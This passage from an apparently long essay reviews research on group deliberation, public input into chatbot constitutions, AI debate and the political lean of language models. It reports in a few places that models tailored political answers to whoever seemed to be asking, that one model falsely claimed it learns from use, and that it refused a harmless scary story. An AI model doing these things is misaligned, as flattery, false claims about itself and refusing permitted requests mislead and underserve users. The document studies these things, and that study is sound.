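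In 2012, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä tested whether rules and moderators could prevent this (*Deliberation within and across Enclaves*, 2013). They surveyed people near Turku, Finland, on immigration and scored their opinions from 0 (against it) to 14 (in favor). They left out people near the middle and invited the others to a day of discussion. The 207 who came joined either a like-minded group or a group of eight with four people from each side. Every group had a moderator, a factual briefing, and written rules about respecting others and giving reasons. Another 369 people only filled in questionnaires.

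| Side and type of group | Score at start | Change | Control group's change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against immigration, like-minded | 5.05 | +0.67 | +0.49 | +0.18 |
| Against immigration, mixed | 4.33 | +1.80 | +0.49 | +1.31 |
| For immigration, like-minded | 10.44 | +0.29 | −0.51 | +0.80 |
| For immigration, mixed | 9.95 | −0.06 | −0.51 | +0.45 |

Grönlund and colleagues concluded that rules for deliberation curb polarization, because opponents of immigration became more favorable to it even in like-minded groups. But opponents in the control group, who discussed nothing, moved almost as far. One likely reason is regression to the mean. The researchers had picked people with scores far from the middle, and some of those scores were extreme partly by chance, so they would tend to be less extreme when measured again.

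The last column of the table subtracts the control group's change. After this adjustment, opponents of immigration in like-minded groups hardly moved, while supporters in like-minded groups moved 0.80 points further in favor, which is what group polarization predicts. The adjustment is only approximate because the opponents in like-minded groups started closer to the middle than those in the control group, but it makes the rules look less effective than the original conclusion suggests. The best evidence for the rules is that the like-minded opponents didn't become more hostile to immigration, even though the Colorado result suggested they would.

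Compared with the control group, everyone moved toward supporting immigration. Perhaps that side had better arguments. Participants may also have felt pressure to seem tolerant, although the questionnaires were anonymous. The briefing may have contributed too, because its writers had left out statistics on crime and unemployment as too controversial. They were probably trying to be fair, but opponents of immigration might well have wanted to discuss both topics.

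### Which ingredients matter

Every group in the 2012 experiment had rules and a moderator, so it couldn't show what difference they made. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019) describes a later Finnish experiment that tested this. Researchers put people in like-minded groups based on their attitudes toward a linguistic minority, with some groups meeting face-to-face and others online. They randomly assigned some groups to follow rules for deliberation and let the others talk freely. The free discussions led to polarization, but the discussions with rules didn't.

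The experiment in *Samtal om svenskan* (Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues, 2018) is the clearest evidence that structure matters, because it randomly assigned which groups had rules. However, it included only 187 people, and the groups with rules also had a moderator. It therefore can't show whether a page of written rules would help a group that has nobody to enforce them.

Other experiments have separated some of the remaining ingredients:

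- **Information.** Fishkin and colleagues cite two experiments in which people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. One was Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation’s Effects*, who studied a deliberative poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut, about expanding an airport and sharing revenue between towns. The Finnish participants did learn from their briefing, and their share of correct answers rose from 43% to 63%. But the people who learned more didn't change their opinions more.

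- **Mixed groups.** In the 2012 experiment, chance decided whether people met opponents, and everyone followed the same rules. Opponents of immigration moved about 1.1 points further toward the other side in mixed groups than in like-minded ones. For supporters, the difference was about 0.35 points.

- **The issue itself.** In a laboratory experiment that *Deliberation and Polarization* describes, 216 people divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organization. *Deliberation in group decisions*, which seems to report the same experiment, found that discussion moderated people's choices even in like-minded groups. Selfish participants became less selfish, but the effect disappeared once they went back to deciding alone. It is awkward to argue aloud for keeping all the money, whereas plenty of people are happy to argue aloud for a tax cut.

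America in One Room combined nearly all of these elements with a hotel stay, shared meals and some press attention. Comparing participants with the control group shows roughly what effect the combination had, but not which parts an organizer could leave out without weakening that effect.

### Less hostility, closer positions and better reasoning

These experiments mostly measured how people felt about their opponents and how far apart their opinions were. Neither measure shows whether anyone reasoned well, because people can become friends and still misread the evidence together. They can also agree because everyone moved toward the opinions of the most socially advantaged participants, a problem that *Deliberative distortions* (2022) calls domination.

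People are sometimes right to move to a more extreme position, as an American was in 1850 who went from wanting to limit slavery to wanting to abolish it. In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) returned to the Finnish data on immigration and found that people who became more extreme were similar to those who became more moderate in their social backgrounds, thinking and emotions. They object to the usual assumption that moderation is a good result of deliberation and polarization a suspicious one.

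A more direct way to measure reasoning is to study the conversation. The Discourse Quality Index scores a discussion on criteria such as whether speakers give reasons and show respect. But Bächtiger and Lindell point out in *"Benchmarking" Deliberative Quality across Sites* that nobody has agreed on what counts as a high or low score. A group could also be courteous and give reasons for everything while ignoring many important considerations.

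Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) developed the Deliberative Reason Index in *How Deliberation Happens* to measure whether a group's disagreements make sense. The more similarly two people see an issue, the more similar their preferences about what to do should be. One of their cases was a citizens' jury on what to do about a rough track through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. Participants rated statements such as "No development should be permitted in World Heritage areas" and then ranked five options, from closing the track to paving it.

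The calculation compares every pair of participants. Suppose there are three. From best to worst, Maria ranks the options as close the track, stabilize the worst spots, leave it alone, build a dirt road, and pave it. Tom's order is stabilize, leave alone, close, build a dirt road, and pave. Lee's ranking is the exact reverse of Maria's. With five options, the correlation between two rankings is 1 − S/20, where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Maria and Tom differ by two places on closing the track and by one place each on stabilizing it and leaving it alone, so S is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and the correlation is 0.7. A correlation of 1 means two people rank the options identically, and −1 means their rankings are reversed, as Maria's and Lee's are.

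A second correlation shows how similarly each pair rated the statements. These figures are invented:

| Pair | Options | Statements before | Gap before | Statements after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria and Tom | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Maria and Lee | −1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Tom and Lee | −0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| Average gap | | | 0.93 | | 0.13 |

The index rises as the gaps shrink. Before the discussion, Maria and Lee partly agreed about the issue but wanted opposite things done, so at least one of them was probably choosing for reasons that the statements didn't capture, or hadn't thought it through. Afterwards, nobody had changed their ranking, and Maria and Lee disagreed about far more of the statements. But their reasoning was more coherent, and the index had risen sharply, because their disagreement about the track now matched their disagreement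 about the rainforest.

Niemeyer and colleagues applied the index to 19 forums and found that it rose in the great majority of them. It rose most in forums that began with group building, in which participants get to know each other and work out how they want to discuss things. Group building made the biggest difference when the issue was complicated. Without it, participants had more trouble overcoming complexity, and knowing that the forum would directly affect a decision could make their reasoning on complicated issues worse.

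*Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (2025) adds three Swiss forums, bringing the total to 22 forums and 427 participants. The index rose significantly in 14 forums and fell significantly in one. The average rise was large, at 0.89 standard deviations. These figures compare each forum before and after deliberation, so some of the rise could come from participants answering the same questions twice. The effects of group building and voting are also hard to separate in the original 19 forums, because the use of one was closely related to the use of the other. The benefit credited to group building may partly come from not having to vote.

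The index has a bigger weakness when the topic is political. Suppose everyone in a group of Democrats and Republicans has memorized their party's line. Two members of the same party match on both statements and options, so both correlations are 1, while two members of opposing parties are opposites on both, so both correlations are −1. Every gap is zero and the group gets a perfect score, although nobody has reasoned. A rise in the index is therefore better evidence of reasoning when the topic is a local road than when it is gun control, where people can get consistent opinions from a party.

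### Experts who argue in public

Unlike these participants, alignment researchers who discuss values on a forum have known each other for years, write under names their colleagues recognize, and were not chosen at random. Van der Does and Mazepus (2024), in *Does party identification matter for deliberation?*, warn that most of the evidence on deliberation comes from settings with elaborate rules and moderators, which may have distorted the findings. An ordinary comment thread has far fewer rules and much less moderation.

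Publicity could help or hurt deliberation. People who expect to defend their judgments in public try harder to be accurate, and writing gives them time to look things up. But a public comment also commits its author to a position, and colleagues and possible employers can read it years later. Deliberative polls deal with this by having people argue openly and record their conclusions privately. A forum could copy that with an anonymous poll at the end of a thread. The poll probably wouldn't be enough on its own, because anonymous opinions also became more extreme in Colorado.

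Long acquaintance is probably a disadvantage. The Finnish participants were strangers who spent a few hours together and never learned how the researchers had chosen their groups, so they had little time to develop loyalty. Alignment researchers have known each other for years, and surveys suggest that very few of them are conservative. With rules and a moderator, they might avoid becoming more extreme, as the later Finnish groups did. But rules can't supply an argument that nobody in the discussion has heard. If a team is deciding how a chatbot should advise a teenager who wants to leave the family's church, it would probably gain more from a briefing that religious conservatives helped write than from rules alone.

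Expertise may also make deliberation less likely to change people. In America in One Room, the lasting rise in political engagement was greatest among people who had started out knowing the least about politics. The forecasters who spent eight weeks arguing about AI risk were much better informed, and they barely changed their estimates. *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* suggests that experts may also focus on technical considerations and neglect judgments about values. There is little data behind this, but a team of engineers could easily make this mistake. A company's alignment team also makes decisions on complicated questions, and those decisions take effect directly. In the 19 forums, reasoning could suffer under those conditions unless the group had first worked out how to talk.

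LessWrong already has rules and moderators, who mostly decide which political posts people will see. In a deliberative poll, the moderators would mainly make sure that the strongest arguments on each side come up. The forum could try this on a single question, such as whether a chatbot should give its opinion on abortion. It could randomly assign volunteers to an ordinary thread or a moderated one with a balanced briefing, and ask them privately, before and after, what they think about the question and how they feel about people who disagree. Asking again a year later would show whether any changes lasted.

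## Public deliberation used to set the values of AI systems

Alignment researchers could avoid arguing about whose values a chatbot should follow by letting the public decide. A company would recruit a cross-section of people, ask them how the chatbot should behave, and train it accordingly. Its researchers would only run the procedure, much as election officials count votes without debating the candidates. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all tested parts of this idea since 2023.

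### A constitution from the public

Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a constitution. In 2023, this was a list of principles that its staff had compiled from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that looks for ways to give the public a say in AI, tested what would happen if ordinary Americans wrote the list instead. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

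A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. The organizers invited only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted more spam. The participants were therefore probably more interested in technology than most Americans. The organizers expected the filter to cause little bias, since 58% of Americans had already heard of ChatGPT, but many people who have heard of it never talk about it.

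The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organizers wrote the first 21 statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Participants could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote on at least 30 statements before proposing one. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They never discussed the statements with each other, so the exercise was closer to an opinion poll than to a deliberative poll.

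Moderators cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates and anything nonsensical, hateful or irrelevant. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot had no means of reporting anything. That was a technical objection in 2023, but AI agents can now send emails, so removing the statement today would mean taking a side in a dispute about privacy.

### How Polis scores agreement

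The organizers wanted principles that people with different outlooks all supported. Polis finds these outlooks from the votes. It places each participant on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and then divides the map into clusters. Here it found two groups, of 708 and 386 people. (These add up to 1,094, which is more than the 1,002 participants that Huang and colleagues report.)

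Polis then estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares together. With groups A and B, the formula is:

score = P(agree | A) × P(agree | B)

The score runs from 0, when nobody in at least one group agrees, to 1, when everyone agrees. The figures in this example are invented:

| Statement | Group A (600 people) | Group B (400 people) | Everyone | Score |
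|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be polite | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.90 |
| Admit mistakes | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |
| Never take sides | 98% | 70% | 87% | 0.69 |
| Put the common good first | 80% | 30% | 60% | 0.24 |

In the experiment, a statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution, so "be polite" and "admit mistakes" would qualify. "Never take sides" has slightly more overall support than "admit mistakes", but it would fail because too few people in group B support it. "Put the common good first" would win an ordinary majority vote but fall far short of the required score.

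The 0.723 cutoff came from matching the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, which was 95. The organizers wanted the public constitution to be similar so that the training would work and the comparison would be fair, so they took ideas in order from the highest score down until they had 95.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, praises the experiment but objects that it involves a kind of majority rule. The objection is partly right. The score is much stricter than a majority vote, since a statement needs about 85% support in both groups to qualify (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72). But it protects only groups that Polis detects. If a religious minority makes up 3% of each group and everyone else supports a statement that the minority hates, the statement still scores 0.94. A group that Polis does detect can keep statements out, but it can't get its own into the constitution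 without the other group's support.

As with pooled ratings, somebody has to choose the formula, and other formulas would protect different people. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) ranks proposals by their support in the least supportive group. If one statement has 98% support in group A and 72% in group B, and another has 75% in both, the first wins under the Polis formula (0.71 to 0.56), but the second wins under this one (75% to 72%).

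### From votes to a chatbot

The organizers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for comparing two answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This produced a constitution of 75 principles, and roughly half of its ideas also appear in Anthropic's version. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

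Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. Each model learned first from answers that an AI had revised to fit its constitution, and then from an AI's judgments about which of two answers fit it better. The models scored about the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public version and 72.4% for Anthropic's) and school math (85.6% and 85.2%). The public version showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Human raters found the two about equally helpful. One model did slightly better on harmlessness, but Huang and colleagues label that score inconsistently, so we can't tell which model it was.

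The models' answers sometimes differed in ways the voters would probably have liked. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public version explained the evidence that it was real, while the other said it had no view. But the public version also refused to tell a scary story about death, apparently because its constitution favored the "least scary" response. Few participants are likely to have intended that. Participants had also voted for an AI that learns from its mistakes, but training seems only to have made the model claim that it learns. When asked whether it could learn new things, it replied "Absolutely!" and said that it got smarter with more data.

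Rewording can also extend a principle to cases that nobody voted on. One participant wrote "The AI must respect human autonomy", which the organizers filed with statements about AI not ruling over people. The statement was reworded as "Choose the response that most respects human autonomy". If a 17-year-old asks the chatbot about leaving the family's church, that instruction could lead it to favor the teenager over the parents, although nobody asked the participants about teenagers or churches.

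Two of the statements that failed were near opposites: that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, and that it should put individual liberty first. The groups disagreed about both, so neither is in the constitution. Excluding disputed statements is a sensible way to find common ground, but it leaves the chatbot without guidance on questions where people disagree, such as gun laws and vaccine mandates, which it will still have to answer.

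Huang and colleagues found little polarization in the votes and suggest that public participation could "potentially transcend partisan divides". This suggestion is too hopeful, because the statements were mostly general and easy to agree with. People who agree that a chatbot should be fair may disagree once they see its answer about affirmative action, as Wei Dai's argument about premature abstraction implies. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest showing participants examples of the model's behavior. They also left the chatbot to handle conflicts between principles, and say that handling these conflicts will need much more human input.

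### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind has tested an AI mediator that helps people find common ground on questions that divide them. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes the mediator, which is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that rational people would reach agreement under ideal conditions. The mediator wasn't designed to set an AI's values, but a company could use it for that.

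Groups of about five people in the United Kingdom discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never spoke to each other. For each question, the procedure took about 15 minutes:

1. Each person writes a short opinion in private.
2. A language model drafts many statements that the whole group might endorse.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system holds a simulated election to pick the most promising.
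4. The members rank the drafts they receive, and the winner goes back to them for criticism.
5. The system writes new drafts in light of the criticisms, and the members vote again.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. In one, a randomly chosen member of each group acted as a human mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for writing the more popular statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after Tessler and colleagues accounted for length. This experiment doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional mediator, because the human mediators were amateurs and there was no round of criticism.

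The machine also left groups less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side of an issue, so a group split 80–20 scores 60. The score rose by about 8 points on average, equivalent to moving from 80–20 to 84–16. The score didn't change among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions. But opinions also seemed to converge when a human mediator wrote the winning statement, so the benefit may come from mediation rather than from AI.

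The majority side grew in 29–32% of discussions, compared with 20–26% for the minority side. The statements still seem to have reflected the minority view. On average, 29% of a group held that view, and a measure based on the statements' wording gave it a weight of 29% in the first statement and 36% in the revised one.

Tessler and colleagues then recruited a representative sample of 200 people from the UK for three weekly online sessions. After discussion, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for encouraging national pride from 42% to 57%. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. These mixed results suggest that the machine wasn't simply pushing people to the left or the right, and the researchers found no evidence that slanted statements explained the changes.

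*Computation and Deliberation*, a post in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. The objection is serious because people in deliberative polls came to like their opponents more after meeting them, and participants in the study by Tessler and colleagues met nobody. The researchers concede that their method may lose the benefits of personal contact. They also note that the machine can't check facts, so an ill-informed group may get an ill-informed statement.

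A well-written statement could also hide a disagreement. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement needn't express a single view, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of where they differ. That works for a public discussion, but a developer has to decide what a chatbot should do. A group could unanimously endorse a paragraph about how hard it is to balance a teenager's freedom against the parents' wishes, and the developer would be no closer to knowing how the chatbot should answer.

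### Asking about particular answers

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and showed each of them 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI also had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave.

People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already learned from human preference data, so some of the agreement may reflect what people tend to like rather than what the Model Spec requires. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

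OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. A researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, while a model separately looked for patterns, drafted changes and tested whether they would bring the rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher noticed things the model missed, for example that people would want the chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. The company then decided internally which proposals to accept and didn't check the final wording with the participants.

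OpenAI didn't always follow the participants. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified its rule on political content for broad audiences, but it refused to allow political content tailored to particular people and postponed a change on erotica, although participants had supported both. OpenAI's defense is that participants judged one conversation at a time and weren't asked to consider dangers such as large-scale political manipulation. That is a good reason to reject tailored political content, but it is also a political judgment that OpenAI made itself.

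Later exercises have reached far more people. Anthropic's *Hard questions* describes a survey of 52,000 Americans about their hopes and concerns for AI, and another of 81,000 Claude users. A company can learn from these surveys what worries people, but someone still has to work out what those worries and hopes imply for a chatbot's answers. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving away from a simple list of principles when it overhauled Claude's constitution in January 2026. Polis produces a list, so a future public constitution would need a different method or a lot more editing.

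### Debates between AI systems

People who set rules for a chatbot often need to settle facts first. A panel can't sensibly decide how the chatbot should discuss vaccines if half its members are wrong about what vaccines do. Two AI systems might help by arguing opposite sides of a claim while a person judges. Researchers proposed this method in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI that knows more than they do.

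Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate on claims about Covid. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 skeptics. Both groups judged whether specific claims were true, once before hearing from the AI and again afterward. In some sessions, two AI systems debated the claim. In others, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time.

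| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Skeptics | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both camps. Skeptics did a little better after a debate than after hearing one adviser, but that difference could be due to chance. About half of the judges who started with the right answer abandoned it when the adviser argued for the wrong one. A real adviser would presumably be right more than half the time, so the comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of debate, but a panel would have no easy way to tell when its adviser was wrong.

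A newer experiment used less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The debate group started 10 points lower, so some of its gain may be regression to the mean. Letting judges talk in small groups after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Combining the judges' votes, with more weight for confident judges, produced the highest accuracy, 65.3%.

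A company might replace the human judges with AI to save money. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges with human-like personas were more accurate than people (78.5% against 70.1%). Carro and colleagues, however, found that debate raised the accuracy of one model, GPT-5.2, from 84.9% to 90.4% but cut that of a much smaller model from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Both experiments asked questions with correct answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions, where accuracy can't be measured. If the result in its title holds generally, a model debating values would argue more persuasively for the side it already favored. Debate could therefore improve a panel's briefing on vaccines, but it would be a risky way to decide how much weight a chatbot should give to parental authority.

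### What the organizers still decide

The organizers of these exercises made many of the decisions that they seemed to be handing over:

| Decision | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to invite | US adults who followed AI | English readers in 19 countries |
| What to ask | Which general rules to adopt | How to rank answers to prompts that OpenAI chose |
| What to drop | 852 statements in moderation, then those with low scores | Proposals that failed internal review |
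| How to use the result | Researchers reworded statements for training | A researcher and a model drafted changes to the Model Spec |

Each of these can change the outcome. A panel drawn from all of a chatbot's users would probably answer questions about free speech differently from a panel of Americans. Moderators who remove "hateful" statements have to decide what counts as hateful, and people disagree about that partly along party lines. A statement against training AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion survived moderation and lost in the vote, which is some evidence that the Polis moderators were careful.

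Companies made some decisions without consulting the public. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues for collective input at every stage of development, starting with whether anyone should build the system. Collective Constitutional AI and OpenAI's survey began after the companies had decided to build their systems. Companies can also ignore the results. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, judges that efforts to democratize alignment have not been meaningfully adopted and that companies have no strong incentive to give up control of their models.

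Critics can say that public input only moves the politics into the design of the procedure. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, accept this even though they want a public constitution for a Danish AI model. They point out that whoever designs the process makes value-laden choices before anyone participates, and that no public vote could have authorized those choices because the process for holding one didn't exist yet.

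Huang and colleagues have a reasonable reply. They draw on Gabriel's argument that people who disagree about principles may still accept the result if the procedure is fair, and they gave every participant the same chance to propose statements and vote. They listed their own subjective decisions, had several people sort the statements independently, changed the wording as little as they could, and published the data. They also doubt that their 21 opening statements made much difference among the 275 statements.

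The reply's strongest point is openness. Anyone who dislikes the Polis formula can download the votes and try another, which they couldn't do if a few employees had decided the matter in a meeting. The claim about the opening statements is weaker, because early examples can influence what later participants think of proposing, and nobody repeated the exercise with different ones. Organizers who stay out of the debate can still affect its outcome through such choices, just as the people who draw district boundaries can affect an election. Most people would want more than one party involved in drawing those boundaries, and for the same reason the organizers should include people with different political views.

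Public input can partly answer the question of what gives researchers the authority to set an AI system's values, and it gives outsiders something to inspect. Researchers still need to discuss politics, because a team that never does will have trouble noticing that its list of prompts leaves out the ones conservatives care about.

Beltoft and colleagues propose a way to keep disagreements that the Polis method would discard. Their constitution would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would include the minority's wording alongside the majority's, with a record of who supported each and why. To qualify, a disagreement would have to concern values, come from a recognizable group, and persist after informed discussion. Citizens would keep revising the text.

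Beltoft and colleagues have tested the process only on simulated citizens. The constitution stayed stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as people acting in good faith held 75% of the seats on the deciding committee. The simulation assumes that someone has already found those people, which is the hard part.

Abortion would almost certainly count as contested. The constitution would then record both positions, and the people who train and deploy the chatbot would have to choose how it responds. Beltoft and colleagues suggest that the chatbot could present the range of reasonable views, follow the majority's wording by default, or decline and refer the question to a person.

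## The political leanings of deployed models and the rules meant to keep them neutral

A constitution that marks some provisions as contested is still an experiment, but people already ask chatbots about abortion, guns and taxes every day. The answers depend on how developers trained the models. Developers mostly wanted chatbots to be helpful, harmless and truthful, and few set out to give them political opinions, but by most measures the chatbots ended up leaning left.

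### How researchers measure a model's politics

Researchers usually measure a model's political leanings by giving it a political questionnaire written for people. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three of these to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One had 1,540 questions from Pew Research Center polls, so they could compare the models' answers with those of Democrats and Republicans. Each model answered more like Democrats than Republicans on 57–63% of the questions, and on 75–82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

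They then repeated the 500 most partisan questions, and changed only how the person asking introduced themselves:

| Who is asking | Questions on which models answered more like Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The Republican's one-sentence introduction mentioned no issue, but it made every model answer more like Republicans on most questions. Introducing the asker as a university researcher who audits AI made almost no difference. This may be because the models were already answering as if to a researcher. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models who was probably posing the questions, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked what that person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time.

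Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that these tests partly measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear. That is plausible, but a left-leaning model might also expect other people to want the answer it would have given anyway. The models that started furthest left moved furthest right for the Republican, which Törnberg and Schimmel take as a sign of sycophancy rather than fixed opinions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because whenever models start at different positions and finish close together on the right, the ones that started furthest left have moved furthest, whatever made them move.

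A model's score on a political questionnaire depends heavily on who seems to be asking, so we can't use it to predict how the model will answer a particular user. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) lists other things that change the measured lean, including the topic, the wording of the prompt and the size of the model.

Some researchers have therefore stopped asking models for their opinions. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026) compare models' predicted votes with how real parties voted in parliament. Andrew Hall, a political economist at the Stanford Graduate School of Business, and two coauthors asked users instead. They found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and that a small change to the prompt made many models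 more neutral.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) also tested models with readers in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They took 200 questions about 20 divisive issues from Reddit posts and had 7,434 Americans rate the models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. On average, people on the liberal side of an issue approved of the ordinary answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama more than people on the conservative side did. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the exception. The lean varied by issue, and most of the models leaned conservative on a few.

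The Reddit questions came in equal numbers from both sides of each issue, so it is hard to attribute this result to models tailoring their answers to a left-leaning auditor. The lean is probably real, but it varies with the subject and the user.

### Does safety training push models to the left?

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that models lean left because alignment is working. Developers train models to be harmless, which in practice means discouraging hate speech, discrimination and exclusion. Opposing these is a priority of the left, and nobody tells the models to honor authority, loyalty or sanctity, which conservatives tend to care about more. Developers also train models to be honest, which usually means following expert consensus, and people on the far right are more likely to reject that consensus on climate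 change and vaccines. Hagendorff concludes that a harmless and honest model must lean left, and that researchers who call this a problem are arguing against alignment.

He is right that a list of harms is also a list of values, but the list doesn't have to be left-wing. Someone who believes a fetus is a child thinks abortion does terrible harm, while someone who doesn't may think a ban does. Telling a chatbot to avoid harm won't settle the matter until somebody decides what counts as harm.

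Developers can also include conservative values. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives examples of character traits the company has trained into its models since early 2024, including respect for "the importance of traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints". This is weaker than an instruction to honor tradition, but it goes further than anything Hagendorff says exists.

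His claim about honesty is easier to test, and one experiment came close to testing it before he wrote. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained 12 reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four collections of facts and three model sizes, and removed the small amount of political material they found in the training data. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. Eleven of the 12 models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and larger models usually favored them more strongly.

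Hagendorff cites this as evidence that honesty makes a model lean left, probably because liberals are more likely to accept the scientific consensus. If so, the lean should be strongest on subjects with a scientific consensus. But in the models trained on facts, it was far stronger on labor unions than on climate change, and it reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Scientific facts have hardly any bearing on whether unions are good, so something other than accuracy was probably involved.

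Fulay and colleagues checked whether the true statements happened to share a writing style with the left-leaning ones, but this seemed to explain the results for only one of the four collections. They did not determine the cause. It could be that GPT-3.5, which wrote the political statements, made one side sound more sensible, although the researchers checked the pairs for quality.

These were small models by today's standards, and later results make the lean look less inevitable. Grok's answers didn't lean liberal on average in the test with readers. Phan, Kim and colleagues made an open model much more balanced with only about 1,000 training prompts (*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, 2026). Hagendorff could reply that such models must have become less honest or less harmless. Researchers could check by testing a model's factual accuracy before and after training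 it to be balanced.

The lean may have other sources. Models might absorb it from the web, but Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work in which models leaned further right before fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning adds much of it. They also found a left lean in three public reward models trained on ordinary human ratings, so the raters or their instructions may be responsible. The politics of the people who write such instructions may matter too. Surveys have found few conservatives among alignment researchers, but nobody has traced a model's lean to its developers' politics.

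Political content gets into models even when developers are trying to do something else, but this doesn't show that franker debate among researchers would have produced better models. Testing that would require comparing models from teams that argued about politics with models from similar teams that didn't. A team that argued openly but mostly agreed might well release the same chatbot and simply be more confident in it.

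### Equal approval from both sides

A developer who wants a neutral chatbot first has to decide what "neutral" means. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, describes an experiment in which conversations with models moved people up to two percentage points toward voting for Joe Biden, although nobody had told the models to persuade anyone. A developer could train a chatbot never to change anyone's political views, but Stray points out that it would then have to hide good arguments, or even lie.

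Telling a chatbot to stick to the facts doesn't make it neutral, because it can still mislead people by choosing which facts to mention. Stray instead proposes "maximum equal approval". Under this rule, the best answer to a controversial question wins approval from as many people as possible on each side, with the same share approving on both sides. In Stray's original version, people judge only whether the answer fairly includes their view, not whether they agree with it.

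Suppose a user asks whether abortion should be legal, and a developer surveys people on both sides about five possible answers. These figures are invented:

| Answer | Approval from people who want it legal | Approval from people who want it illegal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues that it should be legal | 88% | 20% | 68 |
| Gives both cases, with more on the case for legality | 84% | 60% | 24 |
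| Gives both cases equally | 70% | 68% | 2 |
| Argues that it should be illegal | 18% | 86% | 68 |
| Declines to discuss it | 35% | 35% | 0 |

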